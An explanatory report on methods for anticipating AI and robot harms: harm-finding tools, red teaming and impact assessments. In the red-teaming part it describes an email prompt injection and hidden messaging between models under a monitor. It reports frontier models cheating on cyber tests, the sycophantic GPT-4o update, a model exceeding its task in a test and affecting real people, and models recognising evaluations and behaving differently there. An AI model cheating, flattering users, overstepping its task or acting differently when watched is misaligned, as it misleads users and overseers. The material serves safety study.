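People can, however, combine familiar suggestions into a less familiar one. Farsight suggested to one participant that moderators might use a program for detecting abusive language, and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. The participant combined these and realised that moderators could receive death threats from groups that felt censored. A tool's suggestions may therefore be most useful when a team develops them further instead of copying them straight into a report.

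The professionals who tried AHA! disagreed about when to use it. Some wanted it as a starting point for teams with no training, while others wanted teams to think for themselves first. Buçinca and colleagues recommend it mainly as a second check. A team that lists harms before using AHA! can also see which ones it found only with the tool.

These studies used models ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, and the workshop on household robots used GPT-3.5, so their results are a poor guide to what a current model would suggest. Researchers could test whether a current model can anticipate harms by giving it only information from before a certain date, then checking its suggestions against harms that came to light later. This test would still miss harms that nobody recorded.

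### Borrowing a failure from another field

A good reply to the worry about blind spots is that a past incident can be useful even if it involved a different kind of product, as long as the same failure mechanism could operate in the new one. Tang and colleagues give the example of Fryda, a digital wallet that stores receipts. RiskLens recommended an incident at Character AI, a chatbot service, in which users could access other people's private conversations and account information. Both products hold private records for many customers, though they have little else in common.

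This incident would also help someone designing a robot team. Suppose the household's three robots store their maps, camera images and timetables in one online account. If the server confuses two accounts, a stranger could see every room and work out when the grandmother is alone. A leak from one vacuum cleaner might reveal only the floor plan, so pooling the data makes the harm worse. The designer could keep the data inside the home, or at least create two test households before launch and try to open one family's map from the other's account.

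However, RiskLens might not rank that incident highly. In the expanded model, a matching application domain adds 0.823 to the total before the sigmoid, while a matching failure mechanism adds only 0.356. In the worked example, the chatbot leak scored about half as much as the lawnmower. The simpler baseline sometimes finds a better match across domains. For one business software product, GPT-4o chose the baseline's suggestion, an incident in which an automated system had denied patients insurance cover, because that system and the product both affected time-critical decisions. An assessor should therefore look beyond the top five incidents and search for similar failure mechanisms as well as similar products.

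To apply a past incident to a new product, the assessor can first rewrite the incident without naming the original product, for example as "a shared service gave one customer another customer's records". Tang and colleagues suggest then asking what made the failure possible, whether those conditions exist in the new product, and what would prevent the failure there. If an existing safeguard would prevent it, the assessor knows the team must not remove that safeguard.

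Useful mechanisms can also come from outside AI. The convoy of hospital robots resembles the bunching of buses. A late bus has more passengers to pick up, so it falls further behind until the next one catches up and the two travel together. Bus operators sometimes hold a bus at a stop to restore the gap, and a hospital could make its robots wait in the same way. Hospital staff who ride the bus might notice this parallel, but a search limited to AI incidents would be unlikely to suggest it.

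## Red teaming before release

In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. The term dates from at least the 1960s, when the US military used "red team" for the side that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour in exercises. Red teaming needs a working system, whereas assessors can write scenarios or search for past incidents using just a description of the product. A finished system is harder to change than a design, but testers can see what it does instead of imagining it.

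### How a red team works

Suppose a hospital is about to buy delivery robots that use a language model to answer patients' questions. Testing them would take five steps:

1. The organisers choose which version to test and which harms concern them most, for example that a robot gives a patient wrong advice about her medicine.
2. They recruit people who can provoke and recognise those harms, such as a pharmacist, a security specialist and a former patient.
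3. The testers use the robots and try to bring the harms about. One might pose as a thief who wants the medicine, and another as a frightened patient who means no harm.
4. They record each attempt in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, and judge the results against written criteria.
5. The developers fix the problems. The testers then repeat their attempts and add new ones, since a fix can cause new problems.

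For the first step, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from the possible effects on people and working backwards to the ways someone could cause them. The Microsoft team that wrote it had completed more than 80 operations by October 2024. The paper breaks each finding into the same parts, and the table shows these parts for two of its examples.

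| Part | Email assistant | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| System | A program that summarises a user's email | A general chatbot |
| Actor | A scammer | A user in distress |
| Method | An email containing hidden instructions for the program | Long conversations in which the user expresses depressive thoughts |
| Weakness | The model struggles to tell its own instructions from the text it is summarising | Safety training has not prepared the model for such conversations |
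| Impact | The user may click a malicious link | The user's mental health may suffer |

The chatbot example involves no attacker. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when someone seeks it out, yet most AI safety research assumes an attacker. Incident records support their concern. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 76% of the chatbot failures they reviewed to flaws in the language model, 9% to technical faults and 15% to intentional abuse. A team that imitates only attackers would prepare the system for a minority of these cases.

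One bad reply does not show how often the system gives such replies, so testers have to repeat their attempts. The Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias by asking for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender. They generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled them by hand. Fifty images per prompt are enough to reveal a strong bias, but not a rare failure.

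Testers also need access to the whole product. In another operation, the Microsoft team examined a video-processing application and found an outdated component that might have let an attacker reach internal systems. They would have missed it if they had tested only the AI model.

### Crowds, specialists and automated testers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic, an AI company. The researchers paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attacks. In each one, they chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Among models trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless, the larger ones were harder to attack.

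About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. The company paid per set of conversations, and some workers saved time by reusing one template with different words. When three reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the conversations, their agreement with each other and the original worker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect. None of the workers tried to make the models write harmful code, although the models had been trained on some code. Anthropic's staff, testing informally, found a class of successful attacks that was missing from the data.

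*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, including this one, and identified three kinds of team. The table summarises what each kind tends to find, based on that review and Microsoft's experience.

| Testers | Usual conditions | Tend to find | Tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | Few limits on time, and sometimes a version without safeguards | Complex harms in their own fields | Harms outside those fields |
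| Members of the public | About 30 to 50 minutes per task | Many examples of harms that are quick to provoke | Harms that take time or expert knowledge |
| Language models | As many attempts as the computing budget allows | Variations on known harms, and how often they occur | Harms that their scoring software does not recognise |

Combining human and automated testing helps, because a specialist can discover a new kind of failure and a program can then try thousands of versions of it. Microsoft's tool for this, PyRIT, generates prompts and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automatic scoring good enough for simple matters such as hate speech, but less reliable in fields such as medicine, where they needed experts to judge the replies. They also consider people essential for noticing when a reply is unsettling.

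Feffer and colleagues point out that none of the six exercises gave a crowd both plenty of time and open-ended instructions. The hospital could get close to this by lending a robot to ten nurses for a week and asking them to report anything that troubled them.

Large developers now test for a broad range of harms before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, bias and users' wellbeing. The company also had outside researchers at METR examine whether the model could speed up AI research. For a novel deployment, such tests are only a starting point, because they cover the model but not the setting where it will be used, such as a hospital ward where a robot will use it.

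### Behaviour that testers can provoke

Red teaming is good at revealing behaviour that people can elicit from an existing system. In July 2026, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published results for five leading models on cybersecurity tasks with set rules. All five cheated, for instance by searching the web for answers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% to 14.1% over 475 runs per model. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitoring may have missed some attempts. A scenario writer could have imagined a model that cheats, but measuring how often these five did so required testing them.

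Harms that take months to develop are much harder to provoke. A tester who spends an afternoon with a companion robot cannot find out whether an owner will eventually stop phoning her sister. Harms that appear only when many people use a system are also much harder to provoke. For example, a chatbot's recommendation of a quiet beach is good advice for any one user, but the beach will be ruined if a million users follow it.

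A large test can miss a rare failure, even one that occurs in ordinary conversations. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every million ordinary conversations. A test of 38,961 such conversations would have only about a 4% chance of catching the failure. But if 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it will happen about 500 times a week. Red teams improve their odds by steering conversations towards trouble, but only towards kinds of trouble they have thought of.

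Red teams can easily miss harms that several systems cause together, because they usually have only one system to test. For example, the manufacturer of a robot arm may not own the vacuum cleaners that will operate in the same kitchen.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model was too sycophantic. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

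The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills, such as mathematics and coding, and of its personality and general usefulness. The results were generally good. OpenAI's safety tests focused on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide. The company then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those for the existing version. These users seemed to like the new version.

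None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model clearly had different goals from the ones OpenAI wanted.

Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model before release felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Managers had to choose between a few testers' impressions and favourable numbers. They chose to release the update, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

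The release began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so many people were exposed even in those few days.

A red team could probably have caught the flattery. OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and risky new products, and it had expected this update to be fairly subtle. But the testers' unease would have given a red team a starting point. Someone could have spent a day describing fifty bad plans, such as quitting a job in a rage, to the old and new models and counting how often each approved.

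It is less likely that a red team could have measured how months of flattery affect a person. OpenAI admitted in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A small trial had not solved this problem either, because users who enjoy flattery will give flattering responses a thumbs-up.

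OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if those concerns are based on testers' impressions and the metrics are good. That promise would have stopped the April update if managers had taken the testers' impressions seriously.

### Red teaming a group of robots

Robots need a red team that can test movement as well as conversation, and most of the early testing should be done in simulation. Suppose the testers want to know what happens when any two of the hospital's twelve robots fail at once. There are 66 pairs, and if each robot can fail in five ways, each pair has 25 combinations, which makes 1,650 cases. Physical tests would take 275 hours at ten minutes each, whereas a computer might simulate all the cases overnight.

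The testers would then stage the worst cases with real robots in an empty ward. Actors could play a patient on crutches, a visitor who gives the robots orders and a nurse in a hurry, while a supervisor holds a button that stops every robot. Hunt and Hauert's checklist for robot swarms suggests two attacks to include: taking over one robot, and adding a false one that sends the others bad information. The team should also run a day without attacks, because a convoy can form without an attacker.

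Li and colleagues reviewed 40 sets of safety tests for AI agents, most of them software, and found that the realism of the test environment systematically affected how safe the agents appeared. They also ran twelve models through four of the tests and found no evidence that the tests ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. This is partly because the four tests covered different risks, but a manufacturer should not present success in one simulation as proof of general safety. A simulation also cannot show whether an agent would hurt a patient's feelings unless a programmer has included those feelings in the simulated patient.

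Researchers have published exercises of this kind with several software agents. Motwani and colleagues had one language model hide messages for another while a third monitored them, which was in effect a small red-team test for collusion. In a similar test with robots, testers could give one machine a faulty instruction and track how far it spreads.

Tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published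 by AISI, reports that before resuming them, AISI tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring, and reviewed how it designs the tests. For the hospital's robots, the equivalent precautions would be a locked ward and constant supervision by someone ready to press the stop button.

### When a model suspects a test

A red team assumes that a system will behave in testing much as it will in use. If the system can recognise a test, behaving well in it is weaker evidence that the system will behave well after release. Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models, warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently once people are using it.

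Testers cannot rely on a model's output to reveal that it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems appear to be weakening in its pre-release tests. Researchers can instead look for signs of awareness inside the model. Anthropic did this for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

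*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports an OpenAI study of how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. The study compared agents' decisions in tests with similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test.

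Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's true purpose changed the results substantially, and telling them a false purpose changed the results substantially in the opposite direction. What models infer about a test's purpose therefore seems to matter more than whether they infer that they are being tested. The study does not rule out deception, since a deceptive model might hide something only in tests where it had something to hide.

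Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that test designers should allow for a system that understands its circumstances and reasons strategically. Testers can make their cases more like real work and check the results against records of actual use. They should also give failures more weight than successes. If a robot gives a tester dangerous advice, the hospital knows that this can happen, but it learns much less from two days of perfect behavior.

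### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues make the more basic criticism that presenting red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that reassures regulators without solving the problem. All six exercises they studied uncovered harmful or risky behaviour, yet none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half of the developers published specific examples, and outsiders often could not tell whether the developer had dealt with the problems.

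The way companies organise their red teams may explain some of this. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an external team may recommend it but usually cannot enforce it. The GPT-4o update was a milder case of the same problem, because the people with doubts did not make the decision.

Developers can fix many problems before release, so the fact that none withheld a model does not prove that red teaming is just for show. Feffer and colleagues also found that in every case, red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object to the inflated claims and vagueness but do not want companies to stop testing. Their evidence comes from what had been disclosed about six exercises by early 2024. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 is more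 informative. In it, the company describes some safety results as mixed, raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and explains that it widened the safety margin on its cyber safeguards because the model had become more capable.

Feffer and colleagues propose a set of questions that would make empty exercises easier to spot. A hospital could put a shortened version to the robots' manufacturer:

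| Stage | Questions |
|---|---|
| Before the test | Which version will you test, and with which safeguards? Which harms will you look for, and why those? How much risk is acceptable? |
| During the test | Who are the testers, and what might they overlook? How much time, access and computing power do they have? |
| After the test | Who will see the findings? Who has to fix each problem, and how will you check the fix? |

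Deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable does the most to prevent a manufacturer from red teaming just for show. A company will find it harder to explain away three cases of wrong medical advice in 10,000 conversations if it has already promised to delay the robot's launch for more than one.

Publishing everything would let attackers copy the methods that worked. Ganguli and colleagues released their attacks after weighing this risk, while developers have kept findings about national security private. But a manufacturer can disclose the scope, cost and outcome of a test without explaining how to repeat an attack. Feffer and colleagues also want developers to name the important risks they knowingly left untested. If the manufacturer discloses that it tested one robot at a time, for two days, in English, the hospital knows that the test did not cover whether robots form a convoy or how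 they treat a patient who speaks only Polish.

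## Impact assessments and the rules that require them

An impact assessment is a procedure in which an organisation records, before deploying a system, whom the system may affect and how the organisation will address the effects. The assessment can include results from any other method. For example, if a hospital learns that its robots' manufacturer tested only one robot at a time, it can record that gap and name the person who has to arrange a test with all twelve. Some governments require impact assessments, so an organisation may have to do one even if nobody there wants to look for harms.

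### From screening to review

The organisation first screens the project to decide whether it needs a full assessment. A hospital would probably exempt a new spelling checker but not robots that share corridors with patients. If the project needs an assessment, the organisation describes the system, its purpose and the conditions of use, and lists the groups of people the system may affect. For the robots, the list would include patients, visitors, nurses and porters, and should also include the night cleaners who push trolleys through the same corridors.

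Next, the assessors work out how the system could affect each group, how serious each effect would be, and how to prevent or reduce it. They can do this hazard by hazard, as in an ethical risk assessment. A senior manager then signs the assessment and takes responsibility for the remaining risk. The organisation publishes the assessment, in full or in summary, and reviews it at fixed intervals and whenever the system changes.

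A novel harm is easiest to miss at screening, because the organisation knows least at that point. Suppose the hospital buys its robots two at a time and screens each purchase separately. Two robots may never seem to need a full assessment, so the hospital could end up with twelve robots and no assessment of the convoy they form. Screening by the total number of robots in the building would prevent this.

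### From environmental to ethical assessment

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so an agency may still go ahead with a damaging action if it has properly described the damage.

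Privacy officials adapted impact assessments for their own use in the 1990s. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required a data protection impact assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Such an assessment should reveal what a robot's camera records, but the people writing it have little reason to mention that the robot blocks a corridor.

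David Wright extended the procedure to ethics in *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology* (2011). He took four principles from medical ethics (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and added privacy and data protection. Under each, he wrote broad questions for developers to answer about their particular system, in consultation with the people concerned. He also suggested ways to answer them, including surveys, expert workshops and an ethical matrix.

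### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

Canada's federal government has required impact assessments for automated decisions since April 2020. Its *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the rule covers about 97 federal institutions. It applies when they use software to make an administrative decision, or to help an official make one. An administrative decision is one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether to grant a benefit. The rule covers pilots that affect real clients, but not laboratory research.

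The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. Departments complete it at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, then publish the final results. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and the mitigation answers to at most 77. If a department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 or more), the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level.

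The level determines what the department must do next. The table gives some of the requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government amended in June 2025.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | None |
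| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | None |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | The department's most senior official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that projects at levels 2 to 4 must undergo review. Departments can also meet this requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

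### Four robots inspect a food plant

Suppose a federal department sends four robots through food-processing plants. They photograph machines, take swabs and alert each other to possible problems. Software then combines their findings and recommends whether an official should suspend a plant's licence. The answers in the table below follow the wording in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). The maximum scores are real, but the points awarded are invented.

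| Risk area | Some of the department's answers | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | The work is under intense public scrutiny | 12 | 22 |
| System | A private company developed it | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | It is hard to explain and keeps learning | 11 | 15 |
| Decision | It concerns licences | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | The effects are difficult to reverse and may last months | 27 | 52 |
| Data | Images and readings come from networked devices | 30 | 55 |
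| Total | | 94 | 169 |

The raw score is 94 out of 169, or 56%, which puts the project at Level III. The project stays at Level III if the department has 61 mitigation points. With 62, the score falls to 94 × 0.85 = 79.9, or 47%, and the project drops to Level II. Under the 2023 requirements, that one extra point would remove both the rule that a human must make the final decision and the need for approval by the department's most senior official.

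A department can earn the 62 points needed for the deduction from measures that don't address the project's main risk. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, and consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points. A department with no points for consultation could still earn 67 from the other questions and qualify.

The risk questions also give some harms more weight than others. Data counts for slightly more than impact, and a project with the maximum impact score and no other points would reach only 31%, or Level II. No real project would score that way, but a system that seriously affects people while using little sensitive data could be rated lower than it should be.

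For a novel deployment, the most worrying feature is the instruction that a department should choose the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but it can understate risk. If nobody can tell how long a wrongful suspension would damage a plant, the department selects "brief" and gets a lower risk score because it knows less. A more cautious rule would assign the highest risk score until the department finds out.

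The Government of Canada acknowledges that the risks of automated decisions are hard to anticipate fully during development. It calls for regular reviews and suggests more frequent ones for Level III and IV projects and for systems in rapidly changing environments. But a project that scored low because of missing knowledge would not get the extra attention meant for higher levels.

The questionnaire would probably also miss harms caused by the robots' interaction. Suppose a smudged lens makes one robot report mould. Its alert brings the other three into the room, where they inspect every surface closely and find small faults they would have passed over elsewhere. As a result, the plant looks much worse than its neighbours.

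Two yes-or-no questions come close to this. One asks whether the system needs data from a network-connected device, and the other asks, "Will the system interface with other IT systems?" The department could truthfully answer "no" to the second because all four robots belong to the same system. Even a "yes" would add points without requiring anyone to describe how the robots might affect each other's findings.

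### The EU's fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess a high-risk AI system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system, rather than to its developers. It covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, which can include private hospitals. It also covers companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

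The system must also have one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education or border control. Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure, although Annex III includes it. The assessment must contain six things:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own work
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which categories of people the use is likely to affect
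- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the information supplied by the system's provider
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

The deployer has to send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and update the assessment when the facts change. If a similar assessment already exists, the deployer can rely on it.

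No deployer has to complete this assessment yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the new date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A public hospital could therefore use an unchanged system for more than three years before it had to complete an assessment.

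The same amendments make the assessment easier to write. A deployer can refer to or copy the parts of its data protection assessment that already meet one of the obligations. The EU's AI Office must also develop a template questionnaire, including an automated tool. Copying saves work when both assessments cover the same risk, such as a leak of medical records. But a deployer who starts from a data protection assessment may think mainly about data, much as developers who reuse an old model card tend to keep its list of risks.

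### Robots under the EU rules

Most robot teams would fall outside Article 27, because carrying meals or vacuuming a floor is not an Annex III use. A family with three household robots would not count as a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

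The 2026 amendments also moved machinery, which includes many robots, to a part of the Act where few of its provisions apply directly. Article 27 had never covered systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, so the move did not release robots from it. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Article 27 is not on the European Union's list of AI Act provisions that these requirements must reflect. The new requirements concern health and safety, so they may cover a robot hitting a patient but not humiliating her.

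A hospital's robots could still come under Article 27 through a secondary function. If they timed each porter's unloading and managers used the times to evaluate staff, that would be an Annex III use, and the hospital would have to assess the effects on the porters. The assessment might not cover the convoy in the corridor, because that has nothing to do with the function that triggered the duty.

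None of the six required items refers to other AI systems, but the Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" includes misuse that results from interaction with them. Providers of high-risk systems must consider such misuse, and deployers must take the providers' information into account, so the hospital could receive a warning about other robots this way. But the definition covers only uses that the provider did not intend, so it does not cover the convoy, which the twelve robots form while working as the manufacturer intended.

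### HUDERIA and ISO/IEC 42005

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024. It covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first analyse the system's context, including its design and the setting where people will use it, and decide whether a full assessment is worthwhile. They then consult the people concerned, judge how grave, widespread, reversible and probable the possible effects are, and write a mitigation plan.

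HUDERIA is guidance that supports the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. The treaty requires states to manage AI risks but lets them choose how, so they do not have to make anyone use HUDERIA. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and lets each state decide how to address risks from other companies.

ISO/IEC 42005:2025 is an international standard that gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. It covers when to do an assessment, how to document the system, its data and the environment it operates in, which benefits and harms to consider, and who approves the result. Any organisation can use the standard, but it is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it. For example, a hospital could require an assessment under the standard in its purchase contract.

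| Instrument | Must a private company assess its robot team? | Would the questions bring out effects between robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's questionnaire | No, only federal institutions that automate administrative decisions | Two yes-or-no questions come close |
| EU, Article 27 | Only if it provides public services and the robots have an Annex III use, or if they assess credit or insurance risks | Not directly, though the provider's information may help |
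| HUDERIA | No, unless a state adopts it as a requirement | Possibly, when assessors study the setting or consult people |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | No, unless a contract or law requires it | Possibly, when assessors describe the surroundings |

The two voluntary instruments give an assessor more room to describe how robots interact, but they rely more on the assessor to think of doing so. All four instruments could include the question, "Which other machines will share this space, and what could they do together that one could not do alone?"

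### What happens in practice

Researchers know more about how AI impact assessments are designed than about whether completed ones are accurate. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl et al., 2023) analysed the purpose, scope and methods of 38 assessments. Such a review can show what assessors should cover, but not how many real harms they find. Assessments under Article 27 of the EU AI Act can't provide evidence on this until organisations start to carry them out.

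One advantage of Canada's system is that the government publishes its assessments, so anyone can read the answers and dispute them. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a tool for managing the workload of employment insurance. The tool had a raw impact score of 30 on an older version of the questionnaire, which put it at Level I. It therefore needed no peer review, and nobody outside the department had to check the answers before the tool went into use.

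The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, warns that scores from such tools can add risk if users make errors or misinterpret them, especially where documentation and guidance are poor. In the worked example, for instance, a reader who sees only "Level II" would not know that the project was one mitigation point away from Level III, but could work this out from the raw score and the mitigation score.

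It is also hard to tell from published results whether an assessment changed anything. A Canadian department completes the questionnaire twice but only has to publish the final version. If the department removed a dangerous feature because of the first assessment, the second describes only the system without it. Publishing both would show what changed between them, though not necessarily why.

Privacy assessments show more clearly how an assessment can lead to a change. *Privacy impact reports 2025 to 2026*, from Employment and Social Development Canada (ESDC), summarises an assessment of a new disability benefit that identified four medium-level privacy risks and a compliance issue. One risk was that the benefit's systems did not automatically delete personal information. The department planned to add this function and scheduled its measures for completion by December 2026. The planned fix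 is specific, but it addresses a familiar problem that most privacy checklists would include.

The quality of privacy assessments varies even under the same law. In *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how two US departments assessed plans to put radio chips in travel documents. The State Department's assessment was cursory, while the Department of Homeland Security took the issue much more seriously. Bamberger and Mulligan traced the difference partly to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expert staff and standing in the department. The comparison covers only two departments, but it suggests that a legal duty achieves little without someone inside the organisation who knows how to carry it out.

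A poor assessment can also help stop a project if someone challenges it. South Wales Police had assessed the data protection risks of scanning crowds with facial recognition. After the force had used the system in public, Ed Bridges, whose face the cameras had probably scanned, challenged it in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal of England and Wales ruled that the force's use of the technology had been unlawful, partly because the assessment was inadequate. The force later resumed using the technology.

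### Compliance on paper

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst distinguishes two aims of requiring impact assessments. The first is to make firms consider social effects early and reduce any harms before deployment. The second is to create records of decisions and tests that policymakers can learn from. He expects the first aim to be hard to achieve in the short term, because regulators have to leave firms some discretion, and firms can use it to protect their profits and avoid liability.

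For example, an engineer at a robot manufacturer might write that the robots "could trap a patient on crutches". The company's lawyer, worried that an injured patient would quote this in court, might change it to "minor congestion is possible". The company would have completed its assessment, but a hospital reading it would see no reason to test the corridor.

Selbst still supports the duty, because the second aim does not need full compliance. Canada's experience partly supports this view. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, officials compiled the first version of a public register of federal AI systems partly from published impact assessments. Even a mediocre assessment shows that a system exists and who is responsible for it. Selbst also thinks assessments could, over time, help make accountability a normal part of engineers' work.

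Publishing impact assessments makes empty answers easier to expose. A hospital could compare one manufacturer's report of "minor congestion" with a competitor's detailed account of robots blocking a ward, and ask for an explanation. But publication also gives a manufacturer's lawyer another reason to cut an engineer's description of a possible harm. As one compromise, the manufacturer could give a regulator the full assessment and publish a shorter version that omits trade secrets but includes every identified harm.

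Outside reviewers can check the answers against the system itself, for example by watching twelve robots for an afternoon instead of relying on the word "minor". A reviewer who arrives a week before launch may find problems too late for the manufacturer to fix them. Canada requires departments to publish the peer review, or a plain-language summary of it, before the system goes into use, but Level I projects need no review. Since departments calculate the level themselves, random checks of Level I projects would make it riskier for them to underrate a system.

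Sanctions give firms a reason to cooperate. In 2023 the UK's data protection regulator issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, because it might not have properly assessed the privacy risks of its chatbot, My AI, to children and other users. The notice led Snap to carry out a more thorough assessment, which the regulator accepted in 2024. The chatbot stayed available throughout.

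The EU's penalties for breaching Article 27 are uncertain. The Act sets maximum fines for breaching many specific duties, but not for breaching Article 27. Each member state must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the consequences of skipping an assessment may differ between countries. Only deployers that are public authorities must enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, so an insurance company's careless assessment would face little public scrutiny unless an authority or a court obtained it.

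If regulators punish firms for every risk they disclose, Selbst's problem gets worse. It would be better to punish firms for leaving out risks they knew about. The manufacturer in the example would then be safer keeping the engineer's sentence than deleting it.

### Who decides what counts as an impact

Even an honest firm may assess the wrong things. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Jacob Metcalf and colleagues argue that the institutions involved have to agree on what counts as an "impact", how to measure it and who must respond, so an impact is not simply a harm that assessors discover. They studied the history of impact assessment in other fields and found that each field answered these questions differently. They warn that AI assessments may adopt measures that are convenient for organisations but far removed from the harms people suffer.

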